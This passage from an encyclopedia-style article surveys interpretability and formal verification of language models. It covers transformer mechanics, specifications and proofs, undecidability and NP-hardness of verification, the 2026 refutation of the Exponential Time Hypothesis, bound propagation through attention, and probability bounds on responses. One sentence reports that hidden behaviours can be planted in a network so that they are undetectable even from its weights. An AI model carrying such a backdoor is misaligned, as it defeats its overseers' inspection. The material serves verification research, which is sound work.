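# Interpretability and formal verification of neural language models

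## What it means to inspect a language model and to prove something about it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and programmers widely use them to write code. Two fields of research offer different grounds for trusting a model's output. Interpretability studies what happens inside a network between its input and its output. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers applied it to computer chips and conventional software long before language models existed. Researchers combining the two fields ask whether they can inspect a model's internal computation closely enough to prove things about it. An alternative is to leave the model unexamined and prove things about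 the programs it writes.

### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a fixed series of steps. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b, a transformer that anyone can download. Its tokenizer, a small program, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a vocabulary of 201,088. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of 2,880 numbers.

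These lists pass through 36 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block computes an update for every position and adds it to that position's list. The running sum is usually called the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture in terms of it.

Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. An attention block contains several heads (64 per layer in gpt-oss-120b), and in simplified form each head computes, for the token at position *i*,

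$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W$$

Here $x_j$ is the current list of numbers at position *j*, $W$ is a table of numbers fixed by training, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The model computes these shares by comparing $x_i$ with each $x_j$ using another trained table. They are all positive and, in the standard design, add up to 1. The sum runs only over positions up to *i*, because the model has to predict each token from the ones before it.

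The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's list of numbers by a trained table, applies a fixed function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second trained table. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 versions of this block but uses only four for each token, so processing each token uses only about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion trained numbers.

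After the last layer the model multiplies the list at the final position by one more table and obtains a score $z_v$ for every token *v* in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This loop produces everything a chatbot writes, including a thousand-line program, one token at a time.

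The weights are the entries of the trained tables. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. An activation is a list of numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a particular text, so activations vary with the input.

### Why the weights alone explain little

Some developers publish their models' weights, and sometimes much more. The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026) accompanies the release of six models' final weights, 380 checkpoints saved during training, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code for each stage. The largest of the six models has 379 billion weights. *Kimi K3*, whose weights can also be downloaded, has 2.8 trillion across 93 layers, according to its model card.

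Anyone with such a file and enough hardware can run the model on a text and print every multiplication. The printout shows exactly what probabilities the model computes for that text, but not for any other. gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so there are about 10<sup>53</sup> different texts just ten tokens long, and the model accepts inputs of up to 131,072 tokens. To know what a model does in general, a person needs a description of the computation that is much shorter than a list of its results.

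In principle the weights are such a description, since they are finite and determine the output for every text, but they are hard to read. Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares weights to a compiled program, i.e. the machine instructions that a processor executes. In this comparison, the architecture corresponds to the processor and the activations to the contents of memory. An instruction such as "add 5 to x and store the result in y" means little to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a single weight describes how one activation affects a later one, and it has no meaning for a reader who does not know what either activation represents.

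Comparing a network to a compiled program makes the network seem easier to understand than it is in one respect. A compiled program normally has source code that a person wrote, with names and comments, even if the person deciphering the program has never seen it. Training goes directly from an objective to a set of weights, and as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, there is nothing like source code in between. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result from it.

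For Sharkey and colleagues, a person understands how a network reaches its decisions if knowing the mechanism lets that person predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network. They divide the work into breaking the network into parts, hypothesizing what each part does, and testing those hypotheses.

Researchers look for features and circuits inside a network. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that they take to represent one concept, such as a word being plural. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers believe carries out a particular task, typically by computing some features from others. Neither term has a mathematically precise definition. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the feature "a central yet elusive concept", and Olah explains why it is hard to define.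 If a feature must be a property that humans can put into words, the definition excludes anything a network represents that humans have no word for. If any function of the input counts, a detector for "car or cat" is as good a feature as a detector for cars, and the term no longer distinguishes anything. He prefers to describe features as the independent units into which a network's activations decompose, and concedes that this is fuzzier.

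An explanation of a network in terms of features and circuits is a hypothesis, and it always leaves out some of the arithmetic. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the network computes. An explanation may be illuminating and still have low faithfulness, and examining the explanation alone will not reveal this.

### Tests, proofs and what a proof needs

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, in a machine his university had acquired. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, and although one multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working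 life, but users required every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that people can only sample the mechanism as long as they treat it as a black box, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use its internal structure.

Testing does amount to a proof when the possible inputs are few enough to try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains. Dijkstra's argument depends on there being too many inputs to test, which is true of almost any useful program or network.

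A proof about a system requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system is supposed to do. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a specification, which describes the correct behavior for all valid inputs, with a unit test, which checks a particular case, such as whether a function returns 5 when given 3. A specification usually has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result.

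The proof can be written so that a machine can check it. A formal proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, an assumption, or a statement that follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker, such as the core of Lean or Rocq, accepts the sequence only if every step follows the rules. Checking a proof is routine and requires no information about where it came from, even when finding it took years of work or great ingenuity.

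Other tools automate more of the search. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the programmer adds assertions to the code. Dafny translates the code and assertions into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically checks whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be satisfied. The solver looks for a case in which an assertion fails. If it establishes that no such case exists, the assertion holds. Zhao and colleagues note that a solver can also run forever or return "unknown", which leaves the question open.

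Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything the proof does not check but that must be right for it to show what it is meant to show. For a program, this includes the checker or solver, the formal description of the programming language, and the hardware that runs the code. It also includes the specification, because a checker can confirm that a program meets its specification but not that the specification expresses what the user wanted.

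### The largest number in a list

Take the task of finding the largest number in a list of integers. The precondition is that the list is not empty, since an empty list has no largest number. The postcondition has two clauses: the result occurs in the list, and no element of the list exceeds the result. In symbols, for a list $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with $n \ge 1$ and a result $m$,

$$(\exists i:\ a_i = m)\ \wedge\ (\forall j:\ a_j \le m)$$

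Both clauses are necessary. For the list 3, 7, 2, the answer 3 satisfies the first clause and 1000 satisfies the second, but only 7 satisfies both.

The first challenge in a 2011 program verification competition was a version of this task in which the program returns the position of the largest element. The specification in Marché's *FoVeOOS'11 Competition* requires the array to be non-empty and the returned position to be valid, with an element at least as large as every other. Returning a valid position satisfies the first clause, because the element there is in the array.

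A program for the task can be very short:

```
def largest(a):
    best = a[0]
    for x in a[1:]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The proof is also short. It uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. The invariant here is that `best` is one of the elements examined so far and none of those elements exceeds it. Before the loop, the program has examined only the first element, and `best` equals that element, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at some later point and the next element is x. If x exceeds `best`, the program sets `best` to x, which is larger than all the earlier elements, so the invariant still holds. If x does not exceed `best`, then `best` stays the same and the invariant still holds. The loop visits each element once, so it ends. By then the program has examined the whole list,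 so the invariant is equivalent to the postcondition.

This is mathematical induction, which Dijkstra described as the only pattern of reasoning he knew that could cope with loops. In *Find the maximal element in an array*, Filliâtre gives a machine-checkable proof of this kind for a slightly cleverer program, which moves two markers inward from the ends of the array. His invariant is that every element outside the markers is no larger than one of the two marked elements. He proves that the program stops by showing that the distance between the markers keeps shrinking.

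A neural network can learn the same task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers with one layer and one attention head to do it for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Proving such a network correct is much harder than proving the program correct, even though the network is far smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

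One reason is that the program contains a comparison, `x > best`, so the proof can use the known properties of "greater than", such as that if x exceeds y and y exceeds z, then x exceeds z. The network contains no such comparison. A transformer represents 37 and 38 as two tokens, each with its own list of learned numbers, and its weights encode that 38 is larger only to the extent that training has produced this ordering. A proof about the network therefore has to work with the particular values of thousands of weights.

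The network also has no counterpart to `best`, which holds the provisional answer at every stage and gives an invariant something to refer to. Since all the attention shares are positive, every number in the list has some influence on every output score. The proof has to bound the combined influence and show that the right answer still gets the highest score. The program's proof covers lists of any length, while a proof about the network covers only the lengths and range of numbers it was built for.

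The statement may also be false. Training reduces a network's errors but may not remove them all, and if the network gets even one list wrong, no one can prove that it is always right. We can then prove only a weaker statement, for instance that it answers at least a certain fraction of lists correctly.

This task is small enough to check by brute force. Four numbers from 0 to 63 make 64<sup>4</sup> lists, about 16.8 million, and a computer can run the network on all of them. This is a valid proof, but it reveals nothing about how the network works. It also soon becomes impractical for longer lists, because with ten numbers instead of four there are more than 10<sup>18</sup> lists.

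### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "verified AI" often conflate claims about a model, an explanation of a model, and a program that a model has written.

To say that a model behaves well is to make a claim about its outputs over some set of inputs. For the small network, the claim could be that it returns the largest number for every list of four. For a commercial chatbot, the claim might be that it never inserts a security hole into code. Proving the claim about the chatbot would require a mathematically precise definition of "security hole" and an argument that covers every text a user might enter. The definition alone is a serious obstacle. Two clauses are enough to define the largest number in a list, but nobody has a comparable definition of an honest answer or good advice.

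An explanation of a network is correct if it matches the computation the network performs. For example, somebody might propose that the small network works by comparing the numbers in pairs. This explanation could be wrong even if the network answered all 16.8 million lists correctly. An explanation can also be correct when a network fails, for instance if it identifies exactly why the network goes wrong on lists with repeated numbers. Evidence that a network behaves well is therefore not evidence for a particular explanation of how it works, although a faithful explanation may well help somebody prove something about its behavior.

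The remaining claim is about a program. Suppose a user asks a language model for a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the model writes the six lines above. The statement to prove is that, for every non-empty list, the function's result occurs in the list and no element exceeds it. This statement does not mention the model. The proof by invariant used the text of the program and the rules of the programming language, so every step would still be valid if a student or a random generator had written the program. In the setting that Zhao and colleagues describe, the verifier likewise checks the specification, the implementation and the proof, and the model may have produced the last two by any process. A user can therefore get a proven program from a model whose weights are secret and whose workings nobody understands.

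The proof, however, covers only that program. The same model may write a faulty sorting function a minute later, so each new program needs its own specification and proof. Zhao and colleagues also count a program without an acceptable proof as a failure, even when the code is correct, because a user who relies on the verifier cannot tell that program from a faulty one.

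## Theorems about what can be computed or proved about a network

Running every possible input is a valid proof for the small network that finds the largest of four numbers. It would also work in principle for a commercial language model, because the set of texts the model accepts is finite, but that set is far too large. With a vocabulary of only 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> texts that are ten tokens long. A computer that had run a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished less than a hundred-billionth of them. About 10<sup>695,125</sup> texts fill the whole context of gpt-oss-120b.

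A proof about such a model therefore has to cover many inputs at once. Theorists have asked whether an algorithm could always find such a proof or a counterexample, and how long it would take. The answers depend on what the theorists assume about the network.

### Decidable in principle

A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer. The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. This theorem, which goes back to Alan Turing, concerns programs that may use unlimited memory. It therefore does not rule out verifying a language model with a fixed context length and fixed-precision numbers, although people sometimes cite it as a reason why nobody can verify a neural network. Such a model has finitely many inputs, each run ends after a fixed number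 of arithmetic steps, and the loop that appends tokens stops at the latest when the context is full. Running the model on every possible input would therefore settle any question about its outputs, provided that a computer can check each output.

Verifying that every program a language model writes eventually stops requires determining whether each program stops, and no general method exists for that. A model connected to unlimited external memory can also be equivalent to a general-purpose computer, and then the halting problem applies to the model itself.

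Undecidability also appears when theorists let a transformer's inputs grow without limit and its arithmetic precision grow with input length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether an algorithm can tell if a given encoder, a transformer that processes a whole text and either accepts or rejects it, accepts any text. Many verification tasks take this form. For example, to verify that an encoder accepts only texts in which a value follows every key, one looks for an accepted text in which some key lacks its value.

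Sälzer and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists by translating a tiling puzzle into an encoder. The puzzle has a finite set of tile types and rules for which types may sit side by side and which may sit below which. The player must build a staircase with one tile in the top row, two in the next and so on. The staircase must follow the rules and begin and end with prescribed tiles. Successive rows can record successive states of a computer's memory, so an algorithm that could tell whether any such puzzle is solvable would also solve the halting problem.

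For any set of rules, Sälzer and colleagues construct a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the texts that list the tiles of a valid staircase row by row. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column. In the third layer, three attention heads locate the neighboring tiles that the rules mention, and the last layer collects the results at the end of the text. Deciding whether the encoder accepts at least one text is therefore the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

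The construction must store row and column numbers that keep growing, so it works if the number of bits grows even logarithmically with the text's length, but not if that number is fixed. An encoder with fixed-width arithmetic can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so removing some stretch of a very long accepted text doesn't change the result. If the encoder accepts any text at all, it therefore accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, and a finite search can decide whether such a text exists. This decidable case is the realistic one because deployed models compute with a fixed number of bits.

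### The cost of deciding

Much of the theory of verification concerns networks simpler than transformers, built from the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network of this kind for the larger of two numbers:

$$\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\ x_2) - \max(0,\ -x_2)$$

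The last two terms always add up to $x_2$. If $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, the first term is $x_1 - x_2$ and the total is $x_1$. Otherwise the first term is 0 and the total is $x_2$. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so the proof is complete.

Bollig gives a second network with the same layout but untidier weights. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, and he remarks that it is less clear what it computes. Going through the cases still works. Whenever $x_2 > x_1 > 0$, the first two ReLUs are on, the third is off, and the whole network reduces to

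$$-0.0048\,x_1 + 0.9972\,x_2 + 0.07$$

So the network is only roughly right, and for large $x_2$ its answer falls further and further below the true maximum.

An algorithm can do this for any ReLU network by checking every combination of "on" and "off" ReLUs, since each combination leaves only a linear formula to analyze. Three ReLUs have at most eight combinations, but a hundred have up to about 10<sup>30</sup>. The question is whether a better algorithm could always avoid checking most of them.

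Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given range leads a ReLU network to an output in a given range. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a quick algorithm for it would give quick algorithms for every problem in NP. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists, so there is probably no quick way to decide this for every ReLU network, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

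Checking a proposed input is easy: run the network on it. (A full proof also has to show that if a suitable input exists, there is one that does not take too many digits to write down.) For the hardness, Katz and colleagues translate a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make every clause true by choosing a truth value for each variable. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let $q_1, q_2, q_3$ be the values of the three parts of a clause, so that "not c" has the value $1 - c$. The network computes for each clause

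$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

A clause has the value 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the values of all the clauses, and for a puzzle with *n* clauses the sum can reach *n* only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so the construction must also exclude the values in between. The expression Katz and colleagues give for this also allows ½. A simple fix is to require that x − max(0, 2x − 1) equal 0, which for x from 0 to 1 happens only at the two ends. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

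Transformers are no easier to analyze. Sälzer and colleagues show that deciding whether an encoder accepts some text of at most *n* tokens is NP-complete when running time is measured against *n* itself. With fixed-width arithmetic and no limit on text length, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME is like NP except that solutions may be exponentially long, and its hardest problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. But the undecidability and hardness proofs assume a simplified attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to softmax attention, which real models use.

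### The cost of explaining

Similar theorems apply to explanations. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyzed the search for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made only of feed-forward layers. Transformers contain such layers, so the results bear on searches for circuits among a transformer's individual neurons. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit sufficient for an input if removing all the other neurons leaves the network's output unchanged. The whole network is always sufficient, so the search is for a small circuit. They prove that deciding whether a sufficient circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete, even for a single input.

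Their proofs translate known hard problems into questions about circuits. A simple translation of this kind starts from Clique, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some *k* people in a group all know each other. The network has one neuron for each person, all of them on for the input in question, and one for each pair of acquaintances, which is on only if both people's neurons are on. The output is 1 if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pair neurons are on. A circuit that keeps the output at 1 needs that many pair neurons and the neurons of everybody in those pairs. Only *k* person neurons are enough if and only if some *k* people all know each other. A method for finding the smallest sufficient circuit would therefore also solve Clique.

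This network has the same few layers however large the group is, so keeping networks shallow does not make the search easy. Assuming FPT ≠ W[1], Adolfi and colleagues prove more generally that the search remains hard even when the depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the size of the circuit are all small. The assumption means, roughly, that no algorithm solves Clique for a group of *n* people in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, with the same exponent *c* for every *k*.

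An explanation of how a network works should normally hold for all inputs. Even checking whether a proposed circuit does so is hard, because one has to compare it with the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small circuit that holds for all inputs is complete for the complexity class Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, which theorists believe is harder than NP. They think this extra difficulty partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs.

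Adolfi and colleagues did find an easier target, the quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be indispensable. One can find such a circuit by removing neurons until the output changes and then putting the last one back, but it may still contain many superfluous neurons. They argue that a widely used automated method (Conmy et al., 2023) is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits because it also removes components one at a time. Even a smallest circuit need not be the only explanation that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counted the circuits that fit small networks trained on logic gates, but examined only those that omit more than 30% of the components because there were so many candidates.

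### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, then NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but this does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be. For sharper bounds, theorists often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. According to the hypothesis, there is some ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle with *n* variables in time $2^{\varepsilon n}$.

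In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that their AI models had found. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the running time is still far from polynomial. OpenAI and Anthropic both produced proofs in Lean, and the abstract of Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) mentions the company's Lean proof. Szeider read the Lean statement of OpenAI's theorem and reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound.

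The NP-completeness theorem of Katz and colleagues and the theorems of Sälzer and colleagues do not depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold. P versus NP is still open. The results of Adolfi and colleagues are affected only indirectly, because the hypothesis was a reason to believe that FPT ≠ W[1]. That reason is gone, but nobody has refuted FPT ≠ W[1].

One bound on network verification did use the hypothesis. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers whether a ReLU network with *d* inputs and ℓ layers ever gives a positive output. Known algorithms take time about $N^{(\ell-1)d}$, where *N* is the length of the network's description in bits. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm could have an exponent that grows more slowly than $(\ell+d)^2$, so the known ones were essentially optimal. That argument no longer works, but the bound may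 still be true because, as Fortnow points out, refuting a hypothesis does not refute its consequences. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, has begun to re-prove older bounds from the weaker assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], though his seven new bounds concern graphs and set systems.

Other bounds survive almost unchanged. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hypothesis from 1990 and shows that it is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis. The paper proves that if 3-SAT puzzles can be translated into another problem with at most proportional growth in size, then under the hypothesis that problem has no algorithm with running time $2^{O(L^{1-\varepsilon})}$, where *L* is the input length. The clause-by-clause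 network above grows in proportion to its puzzle, so under the same hypothesis verifying ReLU networks still takes nearly exponential time in the worst case.

The refutation also does not provide a faster verifier. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer can store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method practical SAT solvers already use.

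### Worst cases and trained networks

The networks in these proofs are logic puzzles in disguise, and one might hope that they are hard only because their weights are so finely tuned. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that this is not the reason. He translates a puzzle with *m* clauses into a network whose largest output is *m*/3 if the puzzle has a solution. He uses puzzles that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of the clauses false, and in the latter case the output never exceeds 3*m*/10. He then adds random noise to every weight. The noise is small enough that the gap between the two cases almost always survives, so a verifier that was quick on every noisy network would still solve a hard problem. (His assumption is that randomized algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems quickly, which is also independent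 of the refuted hypothesis.)

The worst case is also the relevant one when a network's supplier has a reason to make it hard to inspect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that some behaviors can be planted in a network so that nobody can efficiently find them, even with access to all its weights.

Worst-case theorems rule out an algorithm that is quick on every network, but they do not settle how hard it is to verify an ordinary trained one. Soltanalian says explicitly that his theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, yet it is easy to prove that a six-line function that finds the largest number in a list stops. Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks in the same paper as their NP-completeness proof.

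Training might likewise produce networks whose circuits are easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often return conflicting or unfaithful circuits. Verification has another option, because the undecidability theorem rules out only automatic methods that always reach a correct verdict. A method that sometimes returns "unknown" can still be right whenever it reports a proof.

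## Proofs that bound a model's outputs over a set of inputs

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits on a network's values that hold for every input in a given set. It uses only the network's arithmetic, so it doesn't require knowing what the weights represent. If the limits on the final output lie within what the specification allows, the property is proved for every input in the set, even if the set is infinite. Otherwise the method returns "unknown", because the network may violate the specification or the limits may be too loose to show that it doesn't.

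### Intervals, lines and cases

Take a single neuron that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1)$$

where $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The expression in brackets is smallest when $x_1$ is as small and $x_2$ as large as possible, which gives 1.8 − 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. The opposite choice gives 2.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 2.9. Both numbers are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the output lies in [1.9, 2.9]. The next layer takes this interval as its input, and the calculation continues to the end of the network.

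These limits are exact for one neuron, but over several layers they usually become too wide because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that two quantities may depend on the same input. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. The neurons in a layer all depend on the same inputs, so each further layer can make the limits wider than they need to be.

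A linear relaxation avoids some of this loss. For each neuron it keeps two linear formulas in the inputs, one that is never above the neuron's value and one that is never below it. With formulas, x − x cancels to 0. A ReLU whose input can have either sign is not linear, so the method encloses it between two straight lines. Consider

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

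This function is 0 for negative x, rises to ½ and then stays there. Interval arithmetic bounds it within [−½, 1]. Over the input interval, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x − ½) is at least (x − ½)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that *f* is at most ¾, and a similar pair of lines shows that it is at least −¼. These bounds are tighter than those from interval arithmetic but still wider than the true range, [0, ½].

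Splitting into cases removes the rest of the error. If x is at most ½, the second ReLU is 0 and the first lies in [0, ½]. If x is at least ½, the function is x − (x − ½) = ½. Together the cases give the exact range, [0, ½]. The number of cases grows quickly in larger networks, so practical verifiers try linear bounds first and split only where those are too loose.

### Why attention is harder to bound

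An attention head computes its scores by multiplying quantities that both depend on the input. The product xy is not linear on any region where both factors vary, so linear bounds on it always have some error. For example, if x and y both lie between −1 and 1, every linear upper bound on the product is at least 1 at x = y = 0, where the product is 0. Splitting the region into smaller ones reduces this error but never removes it, whereas splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the function linear on each piece.

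Softmax then turns the scores into shares. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and each score lies between −1 and 1. Each share can then range from 0.119 to 0.881. If both positions carry the value 10, the head's output is always 10, because the shares add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each share separately ignores this constraint and can prove only that the output lies between 2.4 and 17.6.

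*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced an early method for carrying linear bounds through these steps. The method bounds the products that give the scores, then the exponentials, their sum and the division, and finally the products of shares and values. It is used to verify robustness, which requires the network's output class to stay the same for every input within a distance ε of a given one. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) developed tighter bounds for softmax and tested them on a transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), which searches for the largest ε at which robustness still holds, also considers only encoders, which classify text but do not generate it.

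Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the product, rather than softmax, makes the problem hard. An algorithm can efficiently find a head's exact worst case if the vector at the attending position is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, if that vector also varies.

Ataei's bounds account for the connection between where a head attends and what it reads there, which the verifier in the two-position example loses. He also proves that when the permitted change to the input halves, the excess width of his bounds falls to about a quarter. The excess width of interval bounds only halves, as does the range of the true output, so those bounds stay too wide by the same proportion however small the change is. Without such a guarantee, a user whose proof fails cannot tell whether the network is fragile or the method is weak.

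He tested the bounds on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. On every head, they were tighter than those from two standard forms of linear bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each bound covers only one head, and he varied the lists of numbers that the head reads directly, so the bounds prove nothing about the probabilities that GPT-2 computes after its last layer.

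### Regions of vectors and the meanings of sentences

Even a tight bound may cover the wrong inputs. If we change every pixel of a photograph slightly, the result is another photograph, so the region around an image is full of images. But a language model has only one list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and almost every point near one of these lists corresponds to no token. A proof for the whole region around a text may therefore cover no real text except the original. A paraphrase, which may share no word with the original, can lie far outside that region.

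*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) studies this gap using a chatbot that has to recognize when a user asks whether it is human. Several proposed laws would require it to answer that question truthfully. Users can ask it in many ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?" An embedding function turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), and a classifier decides from the vector whether the sentence asks this question. For each of a series of regions of vectors, the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the region. The proof covers only the classifier and takes the embedding function as given.

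Casadio and colleagues measure verifiability, the percentage of regions for which the proof succeeds, and generalisability, the extent to which the verified regions contain real sentences. They estimate generalisability by automatically generating variants of known sentences and checking whether the variants' vectors fall inside the verified regions. When the regions are balls around individual sentences, improving one measure worsens the other. Small balls are easy to verify but contain hardly any sentence except the one at the center, and enlarging them to include more sentences makes the proof fail more often.

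To narrow the gap, the method generates variants of a sentence by changing its characters, words or whole phrasing, and encloses all the resulting vectors in a box. The convex hull would be the tightest enclosure, but it takes too much computation in so many dimensions, so the method rotates the box to fit the points more closely. The boxes did better than the balls on both verifiability and generalisability, partly because their size was more suitable and partly because of their shape. Training the classifier on difficult points inside the boxes increased verifiability further without reducing generalisability.

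A box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. When the language model Vicuna rephrased a user's question about whether the chatbot was human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If this sentence's vector lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it. Casadio and colleagues therefore propose a measure of such embedding errors and want researchers to report it alongside the other two measures.

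The gap disappears if the set of inputs consists of actual texts. Ataei's paper includes an exact method for a listed set of token substitutions, though again only for a single head. The guarantee covers only the listed substitutions, so it does not apply when a user phrases the question in a new way.

### Bounds on the probability of a response

Robustness proofs show that a model's answer stays the same across many inputs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so researchers can also fix one prompt and analyze all possible responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the response to a given prompt has a stated property. It uses the model's next-token probabilities and does not examine its activations.

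Suppose a prompt asks for a name, and the property is that the response does not contain "Bob". Before the first run of the model, the limits on the probability that the response satisfies the property are 0 and 1. The first run gives the probabilities of the opening token: 0.6 for "Alice", 0.3 for "Bob" and 0.1 for all other tokens combined. Every response that starts with "Bob" violates the property, so the upper limit falls to 0.7. BEAVER then extends the most probable beginning that is still open, "Alice". If the model ends its response there with probability 0.9, the complete response "Alice" has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the lower limit rises to 0.54. The remaining gap of 0.16 is the total probability of the unresolved responses.

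Both limits are valid after every run, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves every sequence above a chosen probability in fewer runs than always extending the most probable beginning.

They applied the program to five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using three properties:

- In the privacy test, a response fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails.
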